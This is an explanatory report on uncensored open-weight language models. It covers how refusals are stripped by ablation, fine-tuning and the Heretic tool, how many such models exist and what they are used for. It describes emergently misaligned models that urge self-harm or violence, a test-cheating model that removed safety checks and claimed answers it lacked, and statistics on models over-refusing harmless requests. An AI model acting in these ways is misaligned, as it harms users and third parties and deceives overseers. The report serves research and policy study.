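On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent for the one with 405 billion. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. At 95 percent compliance, the estimate (accuracy times compliance) would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. At 5 percent, it would be 0.03 and 0.04, so a developer who tested only the original models could conclude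 that the largest was about as safe to release as the smallest.

Qwen 2.5 models showed the same growth with size. The estimate is crude, though. A model that guessed at random among four choices would get 25 percent right, so it would score 0.24 at 95 percent compliance. Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model handles dangerous requests as well as exam questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is too high if it doesn't. They used only fine-tuning on the largest model, because their hardware could not run refusal ablation on it.

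The two studies fit together fairly well, since suppressing refusals in a 1-billion-parameter model mostly yields bad answers to dangerous questions, and doing the same to a far more capable model yields better ones. *Guardrails Under Test* argues more generally that capability limits how much help a model could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. The number of uncensored models in circulation is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a thousand copies of a weak model may matter less than one copy of a strong one. It also follows that the same easy edit exposes more dangerous material with each more capable open-weight release, unless the developer has kept that material out of training. Neither study tested whether people using an uncensored model could do more harm than people using a search engine.

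### Emergent misalignment is a different failure

A model that helps with anything could still be honest with its user. The fear that it will turn hostile comes largely from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

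Wang and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to a feature inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o behave badly, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

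Domingues and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as related to the loss of refusals but distinct from it. In Betley's experiment, the model was trained on examples in which users asked for working code and the assistant betrayed them by giving them code with security holes. Refusal ablation uses no such examples, and the edited model still tries to do what the user asks. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects behavior so broadly. One proposed explanation is that the model learns the intent behind its training data. If so, an edit that uses no training data should be less likely to produce malice.

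Uncensoring by fine-tuning is harder to classify. The training examples often contain harmful answers, and Domingues and colleagues list harmful content among the kinds of data that have produced emergent misalignment. But the assistant in these examples does what the user wants, so the training may teach obedience more than hostility, though the model could learn both. A person downloading a model labeled "uncensored" can't tell from the label which method its maker used.

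Researchers also use the term "emergent misalignment" for different things. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or a category called safety. The models then refused less often in unrelated areas, such as bias. The paper calls this emergent misalignment, but its measure was how often the models refused, so it showed that compliance had spread. A model that tells a racist joke when asked has lost a safeguard, but it need not have acquired the bad disposition of a model that responds to a request for a recipe with advice to poison somebody.

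### Obedience with some leakage

The best evidence on whether a model without refusals is merely obedient still comes from OpenAI's "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which misbehaved in 7 percent of its answers on a test for malice. About half of the bad answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions that the user hadn't requested. OpenAI had trained the model to provide insults and self-harm instructions on request, and Wang and colleagues regard the unrequested ones as a side effect of that training.

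Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at programming tests, raised the helpful-only model's rate of bad answers to as much as three times the original level. Nearly all the bad answers were of the same few types as before.

Refusal training did little to protect GPT-4o from fine-tuning on bad advice, but it seemed to help o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of o3-mini for giving bad advice, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. So a model without refusals may be mostly well behaved at first but easier to corrupt later, at least by this kind of training. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on abliterated open-weight models, which never went through helpful-only training and might behave better or worse.

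### Honesty and judgement

Fafuła's experiment with Warsaw-listed shares seems to be the only published test of whether refusal ablation shifts a model's judgement on a task unrelated to refusal. The abliterated models were more optimistic than the unmodified ones but no better at prediction. They were more optimistic in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose, so they were not just following a rising market.

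The abliterated models also hedged less. When each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen. But when Fafuła ran the same decision several times, the abliterated models changed their answers about as rarely as the originals.

A rosier judgement matters more to anyone using such a model as an adviser than a small loss on a knowledge test, because it is hard to notice during a conversation. But the evidence is thin. It covers one task in Polish and two models, both abliterated by the same person. Fafuła also did not compare abliteration with a random edit of similar size, so the shift may come from disturbing the weights in any way rather than from removing refusal specifically.

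No one seems to have published tests of whether uncensored models lie, scheme or resist shutdown more than the models they came from, or of whether they encourage harmful plans that a user has only hinted at. TruthfulQA doesn't settle whether they are honest, since a model can repeat a popular myth without any tendency to deceive.

General tests for malice can also miss more specific kinds of bad behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests, and the resulting model scored zero on their malice test. On more specific tests, it was more likely to claim to have answers it could not have obtained and to remove safety checks. An uncensored model could likewise pass a test made up of questions about ruling the world and still mislead its user about whether it had finished a job.

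Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. For four of them, including dangerous content and abuse, a refusal counts as good behaviour, so any uncensored model would score worse just for complying. The benchmark leaves refusals out of the scores for the other four (deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination), which makes those scores a fairer test of conduct. Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to models fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. An obvious next step would be to run it on popular abliterated models and their originals.

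Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect a model's moral judgement to survive the removal of its refusals. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked unmodified models to help get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests. In 57.5 percent of cases they engaged with the reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often declined anyway. If a model can decline without regard to its own moral reasoning, suppressing refusal may leave that reasoning largely intact, much as a model's internal signal of harm can survive fine-tuning. This is only modestly reassuring, since a model that recognizes a plan as wrong may still help with it once its refusals are removed.

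### What this means for loss of control

Loss of control usually means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Uncensored models are relevant to this risk mainly because of what people could instruct them to do. Alice, an AI safety vendor, reports that abliterated versions of six models answered 96 to 100 percent of its harmful requests, which included one for a militia's plan to storm a state capitol. Someone trying to seize power illegitimately normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Capable AI systems that never refuse could do some of those people's work.

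This does not mean that the models seek power for themselves. To do so, they would need aims that conflict with their users' and would have to pursue them without instruction. Suppressing refusal does not create such aims, and the helpful-only GPT-4o, despite its faults, showed no general hostility. A model that already had hidden aims would presumably keep them after the edit, but they would have come from its earlier training.

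The distinction between an obedient model and one with its own aims gives less protection once the model acts as an agent over hours or days. An obedient agent whose user gives it a destructive goal may gather resources and evade interference because doing so serves that goal. Its victims would see little difference between this and an agent with its own aims. The user could in principle tell it to stop, and an obedient model ought to comply, but nobody seems to have tested that assumption on uncensored models either.

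## How many uncensored models are there, and who makes them?

Researchers have found about 3,500 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, and more than twice as many repackaged copies. Over a thousand people and groups made the originals, but three accounts published half of the copies. These figures depend heavily on how makers label their models, and nobody knows how many people use the models.

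### Two counts and how researchers made them

Sokhansanj made the first large count of uncensored models by searching Hugging Face for repositories, the folders in which people publish models, with words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered" in their names, tags or descriptions. Filtering out image generators and other models that don't write text left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. These made up about 0.4 percent of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time.

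For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidate repositories by searching for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and adding everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates and remove false matches, which made up 30 percent. The remaining 12,360 repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026. They consist of 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges (models made by blending the weights of others) and 178 datasets for removing safety training or similar purposes.

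Journalists have since published two simpler counts. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a July count of more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Text models found by keyword | 8,608 |
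| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |

The later totals are smaller probably because they rely on fewer labels, so they don't suggest that the number of uncensored models fell.

### What the counts include and miss

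Sokhansanj's total probably includes many models that were never uncensored. The search terms included "roleplay" and "role-play", and a model trained for roleplay may refuse as much as the model it was made from. Sokhansanj also kept ambiguous cases. If the search had the same rate of false matches as 10a Labs's, about 2,600 of the 8,608 repositories would be false matches. But the two searches used different terms, so the real number of false matches could be higher or lower.

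10a Labs tried to solve this problem with its classifier, but no person checked the results. The company did not measure how many ordinary models GPT-5 wrongly counted as uncensored or how many uncensored ones it missed. Its total also leaves out everything published before 2024, including the first wave of uncensored models, which followed the release of Llama 2 in mid-2023.

Both studies count repositories, and the same model can appear in many of them. If one person publishes an uncensored model and five others each publish a compressed copy, there are six repositories but only one distinct model. The 3,471 originals are therefore a much better guide to the number of distinct models than the full 12,360.

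On the other hand, both studies missed models that their makers had not labelled as uncensored and models on private servers. Neither covered ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, though Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Every count also leaves out people who uncensor a model for themselves and never upload it, a group that may well have grown as the work became easier.

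Downloads are an even rougher guide to use. The repositories Sokhansanj identified had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 repositories whose figures were unavailable. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may download the same model every time. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may add only one to the total.

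More recent downloads seem to be much higher. One producer's 22 uncensored models were getting over 5 million downloads a month in April 2026, according to *reaper-abliteration analysis*, a web page critical of that producer. At that rate, those models would match the total downloads of all of Sokhansanj's repositories in under nine months. Download counts still don't show how many people used the models.

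### Do the models refuse less?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests covering fraud, disinformation, dangerous instructions and breaches of Chinese and EU rules. The requests were new, because makers of uncensored models might have trained on the well-known test sets. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply complied, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's own on 299 of 300 sampled replies.

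The modified models complied at least partly with an average of 80.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent, while the other four unmodified models averaged about 14 percent. 10a Labs quotes 74.1 percent for the modified models, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

Labels such as "uncensored" are broadly accurate, but the modified models still refused about one request in six, and another 3 percent of their replies were errors or nonsense. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to over 75 percent. The models complied least often with requests for biased or discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests that makers may care less about permitting bias than about removing other refusals, and may choose their training examples accordingly.

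The sample favoured large, recent models from a range of families. The models were not weighted by popularity, so the compliance rate of a typical user's uncensored model may be higher or lower than 80 percent.

### Many producers, few repackagers

Uncensoring a model and repackaging it are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models and at least 1,011 repackagers, but only 24 percent of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61 percent) had published only one uncensored model.

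Repackagers mainly make models small enough to run on ordinary computers. A model with 8 billion parameters, roughly the most common size in Sokhansanj's data, usually stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is about 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to about 4 gigabytes. This rounding, called quantization, loses some accuracy, but the model is usually still good enough for most purposes.

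Three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies. The largest, with 2,905, converts models semi-automatically and has a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. Its operators describe themselves as a team, though Sokhansanj had taken them for one person. The second-largest, with 936 copies, selected models that had words such as "uncensored" in their names or descriptions. The third made 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 conversions, or about one in seventy, which is very little evidence of whether its owner objects to safety training.

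The number of copies per original also varies widely. The average is 2.4, but one producer's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The other originals average about two, and some probably have none.

How much people use these copies is less clear. In Sokhansanj's data, the 47.5 percent of repositories with labels indicating compression received only 10.1 percent of tracked downloads, while the largest repackager alone received 21.5 percent. The two download shares are hard to reconcile, perhaps because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels that many repositories lack. The data also exclude downloads from other libraries, which matter a lot for compressed models.

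Most producers start from whatever capable model is widely available. Meta's Llama was the most common source in Sokhansanj's data, while in 10a Labs's data Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each supplied roughly 30 percent of the repositories. In the same data, the share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Qwen made up 80 percent of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's availability, since several leading producers still worked mainly with Western models. A high number of uncensored Qwen models is therefore weak evidence that people particularly dislike Qwen's restrictions.

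### Why deleting the original leaves copies behind

A repackaged copy is a complete model that works without the original. It is stored in a different repository, usually under someone else's account, and often also in another library, such as Ollama's. Ollama is a program that downloads models and runs them on a user's own computer. If Hugging Face or the producer deletes the original, the copies and any files people have already downloaded remain.

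The repackager with 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of the repackager's work persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 models people can still find. A count would require checking each model before and after the removal. The general argument that models survive removal is still strong for popular models, which several people have usually copied, but weaker for an obscure model that nobody repackaged.

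Deleting one producer's models removes little of the supply. But repackaging is concentrated enough that if the three largest repackagers stopped work, new compressed copies might become much scarcer, at least for a while. Other people could take over, since the conversion software is public.

Deletion has another limit. As long as the developer's unmodified model remains available, anyone with the right tool can uncensor it again.

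### Heretic and the rise in production

That tool is often Heretic, which Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025 to automate refusal ablation. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR that the work used to need a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

Production rose almost immediately. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5 percent of that month's originals. Producers averaged about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Including repackaged copies and other non-original models, uploads ranged from 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026.

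Heretic probably explains most but not all of this increase. It accounted for 54 percent of originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 of the 338 a month. That leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, which is well above the old average of 89. Some of those may also be Heretic models, since 21 percent of all originals had no label showing how their makers uncensored them, and another 17 percent had labels that included abliteration but no tool. The old average also covers nearly two years, so production may already have been above 89 a month just before Heretic appeared.

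The number of known producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055 over the same period. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning. One account applied Heretic to 72 model families in 79 days.

This makes the number of uncensored models a worse measure of demand than it used to be. When each one took skill and effort to make, somebody had to want it quite badly. Now that making one can take minutes, people may do it out of curiosity, or to be the first to uncensor a new release, and may not care whether anyone uses the result.

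Weidmann stopped work on Heretic in November 2026, and others have continued it. He had earlier told NPR that he was trying to keep the tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face took down abliterated models. The description of Vinay-Umrethe's *heretic* repository on GitHub, the main public library of software code, now lists reducing sycophancy and suppressing "slop" (slang for formulaic machine-written prose) as well as removing censorship. Weidmann's original description mentioned only censorship removal. Both main counts end before he left, so they can't show whether his departure affected production. People who already have the program can keep using it.

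### What developers build with uncensored models

Developers also build uncensored models into other software. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. Here is how they break down:

| Function | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
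| Sexual role-play and storytelling | 6% |
| Coding tools and other uses | About 25% |

The company classified 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. It used this label for software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which can include things that are not crimes. Nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

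10a Labs classed the other 75 percent as "ambiguous", meaning that they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for benign applications, so a program that summarises a user's documents could count as ambiguous just because it recommends an uncensored model. As with the Hugging Face count, no person checked the classifications, so the 25 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate of what share of applications advertise a harmful or rule-breaking purpose.

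Few of these 1,643 applications seem to be popular, though stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, don't measure use either. Together the applications had just over 11,600 stars, or about seven each, and the 109 built on one producer's models had more than a third of the total. Another 110 of the repositories mention Telegram, where a developer can offer an uncensored model as a chatbot to people who wouldn't install one themselves.

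Developers seem to choose models that are easy to install. The Dolphin model family powers 30 percent of the applications, largely because Ollama's library includes it by default. The instructions for 43 percent of applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic's extra models could not have started it. 10a Labs credits Ollama's growing maturity. The timing fits, but better open-weight models were also coming out, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

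### Uncensored models as a business

Some companies now sell access to uncensored models over the internet, so customers don't need a powerful computer or technical skill with model weights. This was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers to models from many companies.

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini and several that it advertises as uncensored. It paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, using fine-tuning and refusal ablation. Venice reports that this version refuses 2.2 percent of requests. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play.

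Venice both uses hobbyists' work and adds to it. It sells a model that someone uncensored with Heretic. Community repackagers made 73 copies of the Mistral-based model Venice commissioned, and those copies would remain even if the company closed. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either that model or Venice's paid service.

Abliteration, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, has built its whole business on uncensoring models. It launched an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, the same month the Chinese company Z.ai released the original (Wright, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). In October it added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it promoted to "product owners and defenders" (Wright, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, 2026). The company says on its website that removing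 refusals leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. That is plausible for general knowledge, but tests of other edited models have found losses in reasoning and truthfulness.

Even Abliteration keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce such rules with filters, and could in principle watch for misuse. But Abliteration promises customers on its web page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* that it keeps neither their requests nor the model's answers, which would make misuse hard to investigate afterwards.

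Other companies sell similar models. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers, and can switch a customer to another provider if one fails. These services offer more capable models than most people can run at home. In 10a Labs's count, 41 percent of repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. A single hosted model could therefore matter more than hundreds of small ones on Hugging Face, but the download figures would not count its users.

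## What are uncensored models used for, and why do people want them?

People use uncensored models for sexual role-play and fiction, for security work, to get around state censorship, and for crime. The evidence of demand is strongest for role-play. Researchers have carefully measured how often models refuse harmless requests, but not how many people turn to uncensored models because of these refusals. Published figures on AI-assisted violence don't show how many cases involved an uncensored model.

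Motives are hard to study because many people run these models on their own computers, where no developer can see the requests. Researchers rely on the labels that makers give their models, traffic through online services, forum posts and interviews. None of the main studies surveyed a representative sample of users, so they can show that a use exists, and sometimes that it is common, but not what share of users have each motive.

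### Harmless requests that models refuse

A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for has a good reason to ask, but a thief might ask almost the same question. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built a test from 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They had a model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless lookalikes, then had three other models vote to discard any that still seemed harmful. About 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused became a harder set. The researchers tested 32 models, including these:

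| Model | Refusals on the hard set |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 46.9% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 9.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 6.7% |

These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused, because the hard set consists of prompts that models had already refused. Some of the prompts may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 2 percent of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful, but the share is probably higher in the hard set, since models are more likely to refuse harmful requests.

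Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). OpenAI cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of harmless prompts in the hard set from 57.4 to 12.7 percent over three releases, but the last release refused only 62 percent of harmful prompts. The trade-off isn't fixed, since GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as that release and were much better at refusing harmful ones.

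Newer models still refuse harmless prompts, though much less than the worst models of 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the hard set in August 2026. The models themselves refused between 6.2 percent of the prompts, for Anthropic's Opus 5, and 32.8 percent, for its smaller Haiku 4.5. The Opus 5 figure excludes another 17.4 percent of the prompts, which a separate Anthropic filter blocked. On XSTest, an older set of 250 simple prompts, no model refused more than 2.8 percent. On FalseReject, a newer and trickier set, the rates ranged from 15.2 to 45.2 percent.

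Refusals seem to be rare outside tests designed to provoke them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports 82 refusals in 29,140 evaluations of ten leading models, or 0.28 percent, and they were concentrated in questions about safety.

Specialists have more reason to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts of the kind biologists use in research. Each task came in three versions that differed only in whether the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one under still stricter controls. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Some refusals may have been justified, given the targets. But a refusal can be very disruptive in this work because researchers increasingly have a model run a chain of design tools, and one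 refusal stops the whole chain.

These findings explain why someone might abandon a particular model, but not why they would choose an uncensored one. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others, and they attribute this more to the service than to the models' weights. A biologist blocked there could switch to an ordinary model that seldom refuses. Young found that uncensoring usually reduces over-refusal. Yet producers kept uncensoring new releases at a growing rate after Meta had nearly eliminated over-refusal in its larger Llama models, at least as measured by OR-Bench. Easier tools account for some of that growth, but over-refusal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

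### Sexual and violent fiction

People use open-weight models mostly for role-play, according to the largest published study of their use. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the OpenRouter service. Role-play, which here covers interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Programming made up 15 to 20 percent.

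Much of this role-play isn't sexual. Across open and closed models, nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens were classified as role-playing games, 15.6 percent as resources for writers and 15.4 percent as adult content. If the adult share were the same for open-weight models alone, adult content would make up about 8 percent of all their tokens. That figure probably underestimates sexual use, because the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and a fantasy game can turn sexual later.

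The sample has other limits. OpenRouter classified about 0.25 percent of prompts, and only from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The category data cover May to November 2025. The study counted tokens, not people, so a few users with very long conversations could account for a lot of the total. It also missed everyone who runs a model at home, who may include many of the people most interested in uncensored models.

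Most of this traffic probably went through models that nobody had uncensored, since Sokhansanj found almost no uncensored models on OpenRouter in October 2025. Closed models handled about 70 percent of the role-play in May 2025 and 42 percent in the study's final weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models gained share partly because they have fewer content filters, which is plausible, but the researchers never saw the conversations. The study is therefore strong evidence that people want to write fiction with AI, but weaker evidence that they need refusals removed to do it.

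The balance may have changed since. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that in a later snapshot of OpenRouter, open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to either open-weight or closed models, up from about a third in late 2025. That figure covers all uses, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from role-play.

Makers' labels connect this demand to uncensored models more directly. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that they classed as uncensored, and searched the makers' tags and descriptions for declared functions, of which a model could have several.

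| Declared function | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Explicit role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Explicit storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
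| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

The total includes some models from which nobody removed safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had any. About three-quarters of the rest are compressed copies, so a popular role-play model can appear many times. But sexual uses outnumber cybersecurity uses by so much that correcting for this would probably not change which is more common.

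Role-play also dominates among the commercial services. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran on models they classed as uncensored, and 37 of these offered explicit role-play. They had searched two directories devoted to adult chatbots, which inflates that share. 10a Labs found a far smaller share among applications on GitHub. Muah.AI, one of the 52 websites, charged from $19.99 a month. It had over 14,000 active users, according to its community page, and users of at least 183 accounts said they had bought a membership.

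There is much less evidence that people use uncensored models to write violent fiction. Only 7 percent of the models advertised violent content, and that label could cover things other than fiction. Crime writers do have a reason to want uncensored models, since a model that refuses to write a murder is of limited use to them.

### Security work and content moderation

People who defend against harmful material sometimes have to produce it. Cui and colleagues needed thousands of harmful prompts to rewrite when they built OR-Bench. They could not get them from a safety-trained model such as GPT-4, so they used Mixtral, an open-weight Mistral model with fewer restrictions. Moderation teams could have the same problem when they need examples of hate speech or fraud to train a filter.

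Refusals can also get in the way of defensive work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to screen biological sequences for danger. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences, and Opus 4.8 refused 18. Both refused even more of the toxin stand-ins, which a screener most needs to catch. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, refused none, and neither did a DeepSeek model, although its record was incomplete.

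Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said the police might use such a model to simulate attacks. These uses are credible, but neither man said how common they are, and Schwartz's company sells safety testing.

The need for models that will discuss attacks is therefore well supported, but the need for models with their safety training removed is less clear. Mixtral and the DeepSeek model were ordinary releases. In Isaac and Gervais's tests of small models, training for defensive security work helped far more than suppressing refusals. Some companies combine security training with suppressing refusals. WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models trained for offensive security and runs a commercial service on them. Its customers can use the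 models to test their own systems or to attack someone else's, and the models can't reliably distinguish between the two uses.

### State censorship

Some people want a model without the political restrictions imposed by the government of the country where it was made, but don't object to the rest of its safety training. Weidener and colleagues cite work by Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese substantially more often than models from elsewhere. These restrictions affect some of the most capable open-weight models.

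The best-known response came from Perplexity, an American AI search company, which published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model altered to remove Chinese state censorship. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. R1 1776 had 2,167 likes on Hugging Face when Lin and colleagues collected their data, more than any other model they classed as uncensored except Mistral-7B-v0.1. A popular version of Dolphin had 1,231.

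Liking a model takes almost no effort, however, and R1 1776 wasn't among the ten most downloaded models in the same data. Its size must have deterred many people, since R1 is far too large to run on a home computer. Some people may have liked the model to show support for the political gesture. A state's content policy can also be removed without removing refusals of dangerous requests, so approval of R1 1776 is weak evidence that people want a model that refuses nothing.

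Removing a model's refusals isn't a good way to get rid of state influence. The abliterated Qwen model that Ko tested answered every question about the Tiananmen crackdown but kept using the Chinese government's terminology. Someone who wants politically independent answers would probably need to train the model further on better material or use a different one.

### Privacy and control

Privacy is a good reason to run a model on one's own computer, but not in itself a reason to uncensor it, since an unmodified open-weight model is just as private. Privacy may matter more in combination with other motives. Someone writing sexual fiction or asking about an illness may want both an uncensored model and no record of the conversation. But customers of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found were sending their conversations to a company, so they, at least, wanted an uncensored model enough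 to accept less privacy.

Control is a more direct motive. Some people resent being refused by software they run themselves, even if they seldom want anything the model would refuse. Almost all the evidence for this is what makers of uncensored models say about their own reasons. They seem sincere, but someone who spends months removing refusals probably cares more about the principle than the average person who downloads the result does.

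### The makers' case

Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, wrote the fullest defence of uncensored models in 2023. Many open-weight chat models of the time had learned from answers generated by ChatGPT, and had picked up its refusals along with everything else. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, objected that this gave them all OpenAI's values, which he saw as those of American popular culture with a progressive slant. He gave four reasons to make versions without them:

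- People differ in their values, so every country, religion and political group should be able to have its own model.
- Refusals obstruct legitimate uses, including novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and plain curiosity.
- A person's computer should do what its owner wants, as a car or a knife does.
- Anyone who wants to add their own rules of conduct needs a model that doesn't already have someone else's.

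Hartford thought OpenAI's restrictions were good for general purposes, and that a public chatbot should resist explaining how to make bombs or drugs. For models that people run themselves, he held the user responsible.

The argument that different groups have different values is strong against a single company deciding what every model may say about politics or sex. It is much weaker against refusals that nearly every group would want, such as refusing to help someone plan a murder. The argument is also hard to put into practice. Hartford removed answers he considered biased as well as refusals, and a reader asked in the comments how he could identify bias without introducing his own.

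The ownership argument has a similar gap. Owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to stab people, and the law restricts some tools because they can harm people other than the owner. Many refusals exist to protect these third parties, who have no say in how someone else's model behaves. Hartford answers that the user is responsible, but this helps a victim only if somebody can identify the user. The argument also justifies what people do with their own copy better than it justifies publishing an altered model, which makes it available to everyone else, including people who could not have made it.

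Soon afterwards, Hartford published *gpt 4s rebuttal to uncensored models*, a reply he had asked GPT-4 to write. Its first objection was that he had failed to acknowledge the inherent risk of misuse. Hartford found both sides valid but said his own argument was stronger.

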